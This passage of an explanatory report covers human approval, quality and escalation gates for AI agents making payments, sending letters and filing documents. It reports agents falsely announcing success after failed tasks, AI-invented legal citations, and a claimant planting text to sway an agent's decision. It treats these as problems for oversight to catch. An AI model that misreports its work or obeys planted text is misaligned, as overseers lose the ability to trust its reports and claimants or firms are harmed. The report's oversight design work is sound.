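| Effect of approving | The money goes out today, and recovering it would need the claimant's cooperation | Standard text for this type of action |

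The row on differences does the most to help the reviewer decide what to check in the six minutes available. It should also list what the rules compared and found normal, because a blank could mean either that nothing was unusual or that nothing was checked. The last row contains the information that was missing from the Revlon warning.

A summary written by the agent is weaker evidence than any of these items. Suppose the plumber's report said that the pipe had leaked for months before it burst, and the policy excludes slow leaks. An agent that overlooked the exclusion might write that a plumber had confirmed the burst and that the policy covers burst pipes. Both statements would be true, but the payment would be wrong. The reviewer couldn't find the error in the summary, because the summary would omit the same fact the agent missed when it assessed the claim.

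Good writing makes the problem worse because a language model can write as fluently about a bad claim as about a good one. A persuasive summary is therefore little evidence that the payment is right, and it may encourage automation bias. The summary may also repeat text that a claimant planted to influence the decision. JPMorgan Chase advises firms not to implicitly trust the agent, the content it retrieves or the output of its tools.

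Summaries still save time, and the insurer can make them safer by requiring the agent to cite the page and clause behind each statement, so the reviewer can check the original. It can also show the reviewer the facts before the summary.

### Consent tied to one payment

Even a careful reviewer's approval gives little protection if someone can reuse it for another payment. Two existing models let outsiders, such as a bank or a shop, verify that a person agreed to a specific payment.

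The EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards have required this, which they call dynamic linking, for most online payments since September 2019. The payer sees the amount and the payee, then authenticates, for example with a fingerprint on a phone. This produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. An employee's code for €4,200 to the account ending 3391 could not release €42,000 or a payment to a different account.

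The link is looser for batches of payments, where one code covers the total and the list of payees. Two payees' amounts could be swapped without changing the total or the list. Firms that pay through dedicated corporate systems may be exempt if the national authority considers those systems equally secure. A large insurer may therefore have to tie approvals to payments in its own software.

A valid code is evidence that someone with the payer's credentials agreed to the amount and the payee, but it doesn't prove that the insurer owes the money or that the payer understood the claim. If the agent can reach the authentication device, the code doesn't even prove that a person took part. The rules are also changing. According to Foveal Risk Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, EU lawmakers reached final political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in April 2026, with a transition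 of roughly 21 months after publication.

The other model comes from online shopping. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human is present at checkout. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases made by AI agents. The customer's consent takes the form of a mandate, a digitally signed statement that others can verify.

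AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. One shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and the other shows the payment firms that it may pay for them. Both contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer, so neither can be used for a different purchase. If the customer is present, they see and sign the final basket. If not, they sign limits in advance, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment firms check the purchase against the limits. The insurer's standing approval for a claimant's hotel nights could be a set of signed limits like these.

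AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The customer's consent screen must run on fixed code, without a language model, for much the same reason that an approval screen shouldn't rely on the agent's summary. AP2 also prohibits an agent from using the same advance consent, or mandate, for several purchases. But the agent is responsible for following that rule, so a payment firm should keep its own record of which mandates an agent has already used.

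A mandate proves that the customer signed certain limits, but not that those limits reflected what the customer wanted, because the agent drafts them and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out the customer's wishes. The mandate also doesn't settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong. Foveal points out that giving an agent general authority to spend is legally different from authorising a specific transaction, and that current frameworks don't establish who bears the loss from an unauthorised agent payment.

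Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026), a FIDO working group will draw on AP2 and on Mastercard's similar framework, Verifiable Intent. The software vendor Lumar's guide, *AP2*, still described adoption as early pilots in late July. The protocol is also a poor fit for the kitchen payment, which has no merchant or basket.

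### Trades that outrun reviewers

Approval takes minutes, which is too slow for financial actions that go wrong in seconds. On 1 August 2012, an automated order router at the American broker Knight Capital stopped recognising when it had filled customers' orders and kept sending more. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 a second. At that rate, it would have sent more than half a million in the six minutes a claims reviewer spends on one file.

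Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, according to the regulator's order, which Courthouse News quotes. It lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The firm also had a risk monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that it was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop orders. The orders kept going out while staff looked for the cause.

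The SEC's market access rule, in effect since 2011, requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, Finance Magnates reports. Even a program that halted the router only at an average of 100 market orders per customer order would have stopped it after 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds at the average rate.

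People should therefore approve a trading agent's limits in advance and decide whether trading resumes after a halt. The FSB draft also lists a kill switch, which lets a person shut down algorithmic trading. A kill switch is worth having, but someone has to notice the problem before using it, and at Knight each minute of delay meant almost 90,000 more orders.

Foveal applies similar reasoning to payment systems that don't allow reversals. Someone who monitors an agent's payments in aggregate can't take any of them back, so the control has to apply before a payment is executed. The firm cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that 24% of AI vendors serving financial institutions operated with no human in the loop, while 29% had a human approve each decision.

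Without a rate limit, the insurer's agent could pay a day's 700 small claims within seconds. A cap of 120 payments an hour would give staff time to notice a fault before the agent paid out most of the money.

### What waiting costs

The cost of a delay often depends on whether it causes a missed deadline. Suppose a builder offers the insurer 2% off a €10,000 invoice if it pays within ten days. A four-hour wait for approval costs nothing on day three, but it loses the €200 discount if it runs past the end of day ten. At the example's error and catch rates, reviewing that invoice prevents at most €120 of expected loss, even if an error would lose the whole sum. The insurer can keep both the gate and the discount by sorting the queue by deadline, so that someone reviews the invoice in time.

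Delay harms some trades more than others. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall during the review, waiting costs nothing on average, although it makes the result less certain. A pension fund that rebalances its holdings every quarter can usually wait an hour for approval, but a trade based on fresh news can't. If that trade is expected to earn €1,000 and half of that disappears in ten minutes, a ten-minute approval costs €500. If one such order in 1,000 is wrong, an error loses €100,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, approval prevents an expected loss of only €60 per order, so automatic limits are the better choice.

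The insurer can shorten a claimant's wait by paying the undisputed part of a claim first. It could pay €1,500 towards the kitchen at once, within the agent's limit, and hold the other €2,700 for approval. This works when only the amount is in doubt. If it is unclear whether the policy covers the loss at all, paying the €1,500 may also be a mistake.

### Escrow and delayed settlement

Delayed settlement, such as the insurer's end-of-day batch, gives staff time to cancel a payment the agent has started. This is weaker than a gate because the money goes out if nobody acts, but it suits payments just below the approval limit.

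With escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it only once the recipient has met agreed conditions. The insurer could put a builder's fee in escrow until an inspector passes the repair, which protects the insurer from paying for work the builder never does. Escrow doesn't help if the policy never covered the repair, because the builder can meet every condition and the insurer will still have paid a claim it didn't owe.

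*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that applies these ideas to AI agents. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until an evaluator accepts the work. Escrow can't protect money that the agent needs before anyone can judge the result, as in a currency exchange. For those tasks, the standard adds an optional underwriter, who charges a premium and compensates the user for covered failures. The underwriter can also require collateral from the agent's provider. In the worked example, a user hands over $10 to change into Canadian dollars and pays a $0.20 premium, while the provider posts $1 in collateral. If the provider refuses to post it, the exchange goes ahead only if the user signs an override accepting the full risk.

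Once the user has bought cover, the underwriter can approve the release of the money in the user's place. This form of review has some appeal because an underwriter who approves carelessly loses money, while a salaried reviewer usually doesn't.

The evidence so far is a simulation of 5,000 transactions with an average failure risk of 15%, a figure Hua and colleagues did not calibrate to real rates. When the premium covered only the expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When the premium was twice as high, losses fell by 24%, and the share of transactions with cover dropped from 45% to 13%. These figures overstate the benefit to users because they leave out the premiums users paid.

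Popularity was also a poor guide to whether the cover was sound. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risky transaction attracted 82% of users with its low price and lost far more money. Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Two of the researchers work at the start-up T54. It publishes the standard's code, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, so it has an interest in the standard's adoption.

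Insurance also can't replace the gate on refusals. An underwriter can reimburse a payment made to the wrong person, but can't give back the weeks a family spends without a usable kitchen after a wrongful refusal.

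## Quality gates: review before anything leaves the organisation

A letter is harder to review than a payment. A reviewer can compare a payment's amount, payee and account with records, but a letter may make 20 separate statements and can also mislead by leaving something out. Most of the possible errors are small, but they add up across statements, as they do across an agent's steps. If each of 20 independent statements is 99% likely to be right, about 18% of letters contain at least one error. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, almost 8% of letters still go out with at least one.

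The insurer can correct a letter after sending it, but by the time the correction arrives, the claimant may have cancelled the builder or given up on a valid claim.

What a reviewer should look for depends on the document:

| Document | What software can check | What a person has to judge | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer letter | Amounts, dates, policy wording | Whether the stated reason fits the facts | A corrected letter, which may arrive after the customer has acted |
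| Clinical message | Medicine names and doses against the patient's record | Whether the symptoms need urgent care | A phone call, perhaps too late |
| Court filing | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument | A corrected filing and possibly a fine |
| Regulatory report | Totals against the ledger, required fields | Whether an estimate or omission is defensible | A resubmission and an explanation |
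| Published advice | Sources, figures, required warnings | Whether an ordinary reader would be misled | A correction that many readers of the original never see |

### From draft to sent letter

Suppose a leaking pipe has brought down a second claimant's ceiling. The policy excludes slow leaks, and a reviewer at the decision gate has agreed to refuse the €3,100 claim. In its draft letter, the agent writes that the policy excludes water damage from pipes, that a plumber found the leak had lasted for months, that the insurer will not pay the €3,700 claimed, and that the decision is final.

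Software should check the draft first, so that the reviewer doesn't spend attention on wrong digits. It needs to run four checks:

- Required content. The insurer's refusals have to name the clause and explain how to contest the decision. This draft does neither.
- Figures against source data. The claim file shows €3,100, so €3,700 is wrong.
- Citations. The draft paraphrases the exclusion and drops the word "slow", which turns a narrow exclusion into a broad one. Software can't reliably judge a paraphrase, but if the insurer requires the letter to quote the clause word for word, a simple comparison with the policy will find the change.
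- Personal data. The agent has copied the upstairs neighbour's name and phone number from the plumber's report.

The agent corrects the draft and the software runs every check again. If a check can't run because the policy database is down, the letter should wait. These checks remove much of the reviewer's work. If software reliably verifies 15 of the 20 statements, about 5% of letters still contain an error when the reviewer opens them, and about 2% still contain one when they are sent.

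The reviewer then reads for claims and consequences. A 400-word letter takes about two minutes to read, which leaves four of the insurer's six minutes for the file. The reviewer does better to read the file first and note what the letter should contain, because omissions are hard to notice in a fluent draft. Here the reviewer reads in the plumber's report that the joint "may have been leaking for some weeks", but the letter says months. Softening that sentence would make the letter accurate but still leave the claimant with a refusal that the evidence may not support, so the reviewer should send the claim back to the decision gate.

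Suppose a surveyor then dates the leak to at least four months earlier, the refusal stands, and the new letter quotes the surveyor. The reviewer considers what the claimant is likely to do after reading it. A claimant who thinks the matter is closed won't send the photographs that might have changed the outcome, so the letter should say what further evidence the insurer would consider.

Finally, the system releases exactly the version the reviewer approved. The fingerprint that protects a payment can also protect a letter if it covers the text, the attachments and the recipient's address. Edits are far more common in letters than in payments, so sending every edited letter to a second person would be excessive. After a spelling correction, rerunning the automatic checks is enough, but if the amount, the reason or a deadline changes, someone must read the letter again.

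A Louisiana lawyer's brief went wrong at this last step. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without rereading it or having the clerk review it. The judge found seven quotations that were misrepresented or did not appear in the cited rulings, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

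### Doctors reading drafted replies

Biro and colleagues used a simulation to test how well professionals review AI drafts, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

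Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four AI-drafted messages that contained errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

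At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and on average a doctor missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. An edit in the log is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the substance.

The doctors' own impressions were a poor guide. Ninety per cent found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

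This small simulation used fictitious patients and had no comparison group of doctors writing without drafts, so it can't show whether AI made their replies worse. It still gives a designer reason to doubt an assumed catch rate of 60%. If the insurer's reviewers caught only a third of errors, the loss at which a review pays for itself would rise from €500 to €900.

Reviewers do much better on some kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note knows what it should say, which probably explains much of the difference. The same paper warns that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Two of the four planted errors in the simulation were failures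 to recognise an emergency.

Careful review also uses up the time that AI drafting was supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit the ones they used, and did not consistently save time. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations had similar findings. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. A hospital should therefore measure the time from opening a message to sending the reply, including the review, before it counts any savings.

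### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the largest public record of AI errors that left the organisation. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions involving material that an AI system invented. According to the vendor Vaquill AI (2026), the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

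That total is a poor measure of how often law firms' reviews fail. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Most of the people involved also had no review step. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a LawDistrict analysis which found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. The problem may be easing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

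Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had a review step, but in April 2026 it filed a motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with inaccurate citations, some of them invented by AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge on 18 April, ten days after the filing.

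Dietderich's letter said that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies, and that a secondary review "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). The firm already had training and written rules, but neither would stop a filing by itself. A gate that held the motion until someone had opened every cited source and recorded the result would have been harder to bypass by accident.

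Software can do part of that work. LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. A search of a legal database should expose the first two kinds, which make up almost three quarters of the total. Someone has to read the ruling to catch the rest. In a Colorado case described in Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026), a man representing himself cited real decisions for things they never held, and described one outcome as the opposite of the court's decision.

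AI review of a legal brief is a poor substitute for looking up the cited cases. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Of the 60 cases cited, 14 did not exist. After more false citations appeared in later filings, the judge entered a default judgment against the client and ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000 in fees and costs.

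### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Published advice can fail in the same way. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000, and the department published the report in July 2025. According to the Associated Press, it contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist.

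Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. Rudge went on to find about 20 errors. Deloitte agreed to return the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version that October disclosed that the team had used a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

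The recommendations may well be sound, but readers cannot test them by following references to works that do not exist. Few reviewers at a consultancy or a ministry could be expected to know the supposed author's work as Rudge did. But any reviewer could have searched for every title in the bibliography and discovered before publication that some of the works did not exist.

### FINRA's line between approval and later review

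American brokerage firms have long had rules on which messages someone must approve before use. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience:

- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, meaning a licensed supervisor, must usually approve it before use.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm must supervise and review it under Rule 3110, but needn't approve each message in advance.
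- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors. The firm writes its own review procedures, and if these don't require review before use, it must train staff and follow up on whether they comply.

The exceptions depend mostly on content. A message to thousands of retail investors can go out without prior approval if it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. Posts on interactive online forums are also exempt. The firm must still supervise both kinds of message as it supervises correspondence. A firm may also skip approval for a communication that another firm has filed with FINRA, if FINRA found that it appeared consistent with its standards and the firm using it makes no material changes.

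All messages must be fair and balanced. Firms may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims, or leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. They also generally may not predict investment performance, but on 15 October 2026 the SEC approved an exception for projections aimed at suitable investors. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* (2026) notes that FINRA has not yet set a start date.

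For retail communications, firms must keep a copy and record the dates of use, the approver's name and the date of approval. If no principal approved the message before use, they must record who prepared or distributed it. Under Rule 3110's supplementary material, merely opening correspondence does not count as reviewing it.

FINRA's audience limit of 25 made sense when reaching many people meant sending them the same text. An agent can write 1,000 differently worded letters in a day, each to one customer, and each would probably count as correspondence even if they all repeated the same mistake. A firm that copies FINRA's approach should therefore count how many people a shared instruction or data source affects, as well as how many receive the same text.

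FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed a different approach, in which each firm would decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The firm would consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message, whether the message recommends anything, and the firm's past problems. Firms that released some messages without prior review would have to train staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence of both.

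One reason for the change, FINRA says, is that the speed and volume of AI-written messages make prior approval harder to apply. For such messages, a firm could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. The content standards would stay the same. Comments closed on 11 September. As Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* explains, any change would need a separate filing and the SEC's approval, so firms can't rely on the proposal yet.

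The notice also contains rare figures on how often human approval misses violations. A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Even so, FINRA's staff found that 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use between 2023 and 2025 broke its standards, as did 24% of the 4,501 filed before use. Of the communications that new firms filed in their first year, 69% broke the standards.

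These figures show that licensed supervisors leave a good deal uncorrected in the material they sign off, particularly at firms new to the rules. The figures cover only the kinds of material that firms file, and they don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the drafts that principals stopped. Like firms new to the rules, an organisation with a new drafting agent might reasonably expect a difficult first year, and could start with stricter review than it means to keep.

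When review happens after release, a misleading advertisement could run for about five weeks before FINRA tells the firm to fix it. A firm may have ten business days after first use to file the advertisement, and FINRA's staff took another 15 on average in 2025 to review filings.

### Reading everything, a sample or a template

If the insurer sends one letter per claim, its options compare like this:

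| Method | Daily cost | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every letter | 100 hours, €6,000 | Every recipient, up to the catch rate | Tired reviewers and long waits |
| Read 5% before release | 5 hours, €300 | The recipients in the sample, and others if a reviewer spots a repeated fault | At a catch rate of 60%, it directly stops only 3% of errors |
| Use approved templates | Little per letter, plus the work of approving each template | Recipients whose cases fit the wording | Correct wording in the wrong case |

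Reading every letter that confirms a full payment is hard to justify, because these letters vary little and software can fill in the amount and date from the payment system. Sampling lets the insurer judge whether its letters are generally sound, but it protects the 950 people whose letters nobody read only if the reviewer finds a fault that affects them too. Sample size is a question for the audit gate.

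With a template, the careful review happens before the agent uses it. A lawyer can spend a day on one refusal paragraph that the insurer will use thousands of times. Software must then ensure that the agent changes only the permitted fields, because an agent that "improves" approved wording is writing new text. FINRA has a similar rule for documents based on templates that a firm has already filed. The firm needn't file them again if it only updates statistics or makes other narrowly defined changes, such as describing past market events, but it still needs a principal's approval.

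Templates can't determine whether their wording applies to a particular claim. A well-drafted paragraph about slow leaks is still wrong for a pipe that burst overnight, and choosing the right paragraph is part of deciding the claim.

The insurer would do best to combine the methods. It could use templates for letters about full payments and read a sample of those letters, while a person reads every refusal and every letter that doesn't fit a template. If 50 letters a day are refusals and another 30 need free text, one reviewer can read all 80 in an eight-hour day for €480.

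### AGO and the release of a new version

Once most letters go out without human review, their quality depends on the system that writes them, and someone has to decide whether each new version of that system is good enough. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate that the Italian consultancy Protom uses with its clients to make this decision. It covers systems that look up documents and answer from them, and it approves versions of a system rather than individual letters.

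AGO runs a version on a set of test cases and gives each case one of four results: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. It first runs fixed checks, such as those for expected sources and forbidden phrases, and then applies rules for personal data, secrets and attempts to manipulate the system. After that, a language model, the "judge", scores whether the answer is relevant and supported by the retrieved documents.

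One critical failure, such as leaked personal data, blocks the whole version. If any case needs manual review or lacks evidence, a person has to check it before release. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, so a judge that crashes can't produce a clean report.

AGO also compares the new version with the old one. A simple pass rate can mislead on a small test. If 18 of 20 test letters pass, the observed rate is 90%, but under AGO's default assumptions the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 70% to 97%. AGO therefore estimates the probability that the new version is worse by more than a set margin:

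**ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)**

Here p_A and p_B are the true pass rates of the old and new versions, and δ is the smallest decline that matters, three percentage points by default. AGO blocks the new version if ρ is at least 0.8. If ρ is lower but still at least 0.5, or 0.4 in a stricter setting, AGO sends the version to manual review.

Zeloni and colleagues tested this comparison on simulated data in which the new version was five points worse. A naive gate, which promoted any version whose observed pass rate had fallen by no more than three points, let through 29% to 42% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases. AGO's stricter setting let through 22% to 35%. Even with 200 test cases, it promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions without human review. When the two versions were equally good, it blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of new versions. AGO's default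 setting sometimes performed no better than the naive gate.

The improvement is real but modest, and it comes from asking people to check more often. A five-point decline is also hard to detect with so few cases, so an insurer that cares about declines that small needs a larger test set or has to keep reading some letters after release.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the judges on real AI answers from a public collection of 12 datasets. They measured how often a judge scored a supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing gives 0.5. The cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.60, although its output was always well formed and its explanations plausible. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts, the material closest to an insurance policy. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

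AGO therefore tests the judge on each client's own material before its scores can block anything. The test requires at least 100 cases, each labelled independently by two people, and must be repeated whenever the judge model changes. At the insurer's rates, those 200 readings would take 20 hours and cost €1,200, a fifth of the cost of reading every letter for one day.

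## Escalation gates: when the agent should stop and ask

An escalation gate saves reviewers' time by stopping only the cases that a signal flags. About 20 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims are wrong. If the signal flagged exactly those 20, reviewing them would cost €120 a day instead of €6,000 for all 1,000, and reviewers would catch just as many errors.

No real uncertainty signal catches every claim the agent gets wrong, and the ones it misses never reach a person. These are often mistakes the agent is confident about. An agent that overlooks an insurance policy's exclusion for slow leaks, for example, will probably rate a slow-leak claim as straightforward, because the claim would be straightforward without that exclusion.

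### The confidence at which asking pays

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should reject an item and pass it on instead of classifying it. If a correct answer carries no penalty, the system should reject an item when the chance of misclassifying it exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

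Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejection, but a human reviewer may still miss the error. The expected-loss rule for placing gates already allows for this, since a review pays when p × d × L > c. Solving for p gives the point at which the agent should ask:

**ask when p > c ÷ (d × L)**

At the insurer, a review costs €6 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If an error costs €500, the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds 6 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or 2%, which means when its confidence is below 98%. The cut-off would be 98.8% with perfect reviewers and 94% with reviewers who catch only 20% of errors. The agent should ask less often when reviewers catch fewer errors, because each review then prevents less loss on average.

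DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a single threshold of this form minimises expected cost. They assume that the person who receives a case always gets it right and that the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. They also show that expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the agent's confidence.

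Suppose the agent is 99% confident in each of a group of claims but is right on only 90% of them. It never asks for a review, because 99% is above the cut-off. If it were right 99% of the time, a review would save an average of €3 and cost €6. At 90%, a review would save €30, so each unreviewed claim costs the insurer €24 more than a reviewed one. With 100 such claims a day, the insurer loses €2,400 a day and pays ten wrong claims, six of which reviewers would have stopped.

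The opposite mistake is much cheaper. An agent that is right 99% of the time but reports 95% confidence wastes €3 on each claim it sends to a person unnecessarily. If the insurer has to accept some bias, it should prefer an agent that asks too often, as long as reviewers can keep up.

Large losses make the rule harder to use. If an error would cost the insurer the whole €4,200 kitchen payment, the cut-off rises to almost 99.8%. To be 95% sure that claims above the cut-off are that reliable, the insurer would have to check about 1,260 of them and find no errors. That is another reason to keep the decision gate on every large claim and use escalation for the smaller ones.

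### Estimating the chance of error

The easiest signal to get is the agent's stated confidence. The insurer asks the agent for a percentage with each proposal, then has staff check a few hundred past claims at each level. If the agent was right on 450 of the 500 claims it rated at 99%, the software should treat "99%" as 90%. This correction assumes that new claims resemble the checked ones. It also adjusts only the average and doesn't identify which tenth of the claims are wrong, so all the claims rated at 99% now go to a reviewer.

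A second signal is disagreement between repeated runs. The system processes the same claim in five separate runs that don't share answers, and asks a person if the amounts or decisions differ. This needs no labelled past cases, but it multiplies the token bill by five and misses errors that repeat in every run, such as when the agent misreads a clause the same way each time.

The insurer could also train a separate predictor on completed claims that staff have labelled right or wrong. The predictor can use facts the agent doesn't report, such as which records it opened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this approach on agents that announce success after failing. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, these false announcements made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Across models, the rate ranged from 13%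 to 89%.

Simple classifiers detected these failures well. In AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of calls scored 0.95 on tasks it had not seen in training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the failed runs there, the agent often read records, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. In a second benchmark, a classifier that used only the words of the agent's closing message scored 0.83. Language models acting as judges did worse, because they treated long and complicated action sequences as evidence of success.

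An imperfect predictor can still be very useful. Suppose the insurer's predictor flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of sound ones. It would send reviewers 114 claims a day, 16 of them wrong, and the reviews would cost €684. The reviewers would stop nine or ten errors, compared with one or two if they read 114 claims chosen at random. But the classifiers in the study were used on the same benchmark they had learned from, so the insurer would need labelled failures from its own claims, and new ones after each significant change to the agent.

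Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns past cases into a threshold with a stated error rate. It needs a model that assigns a probability to each possible decision, such as pay, refuse or pay in part. For a 2% error rate, the insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Take 999 past claims whose correct decisions are known and which played no part in training the model.
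2. Score each claim as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct decision, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 980th smallest. Suppose it is 0.95.
4. For a new claim, keep every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 5%.
5. Let the agent continue if exactly one decision remains, and ask a person otherwise.

The remaining decisions will include the correct one at least 98% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although with a poor model several decisions will often remain and the agent will have to ask. The guarantee requires past and new claims to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order makes no difference. A storm, a change in policy wording or a new type of fraud breaks that assumption.

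The 2% is also an average over all claims, including those that go to a person. If 700 of 1,000 claims have one decision left and all 20 misses fall among them, the agent is wrong on 2.9% of the claims it handles alone. An insurer that cares about the error rate on those claims has to measure it separately.

### Errors over many steps

These methods work best on a single answer that someone can mark right or wrong. An agent's task has several steps, and the outcome may be known only at the end. If the agent is 99% sure of each of the three steps before payment, no step falls below the 98% cut-off, so it doesn't ask. But if the steps are independent, the whole claim has only about a 97% chance of being right, which is below the cut-off, and the agent should have asked.

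The signal should therefore estimate whether the whole task will succeed, and the software should update that estimate as the work proceeds. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a stopping problem. At each point, the agent uses a predictor trained on complete past runs to compare the expected loss from continuing with the expected loss from handing over. Stopping early avoids wasting work on an attempt that will fail, but continuing may show that the difficulty was minor.

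Shaikh proves that the extra loss from badly timed handovers depends on how well calibrated the predictor is, and identifies "confidently wrong" predictions as the failure that matters most. In this design, the agent hands over to a stronger model. An insurer could try that before involving a person, but the stronger model may miss the same things as the first, so a person is still needed where the rules or the stakes require one.

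### Do agents know when to ask?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on tasks with recorded human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had cancelled a hotel booking, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. In the main experiment, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, so the researchers could see how sure a model had to be before it acted.

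The models differed widely in how readily they asked. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini were as likely to act as to ask when accuracy was only about 55%. Llama 4 Maverick reached that point at 92%, and two models tended to ask at any accuracy. Model size did not predict caution, since GPT-5-nano was far more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini. A firm that changes only its model could therefore see its escalation queue double or almost disappear.

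When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments. A bank should check calibration separately for each kind of case, because large errors may cancel out in the overall figure.

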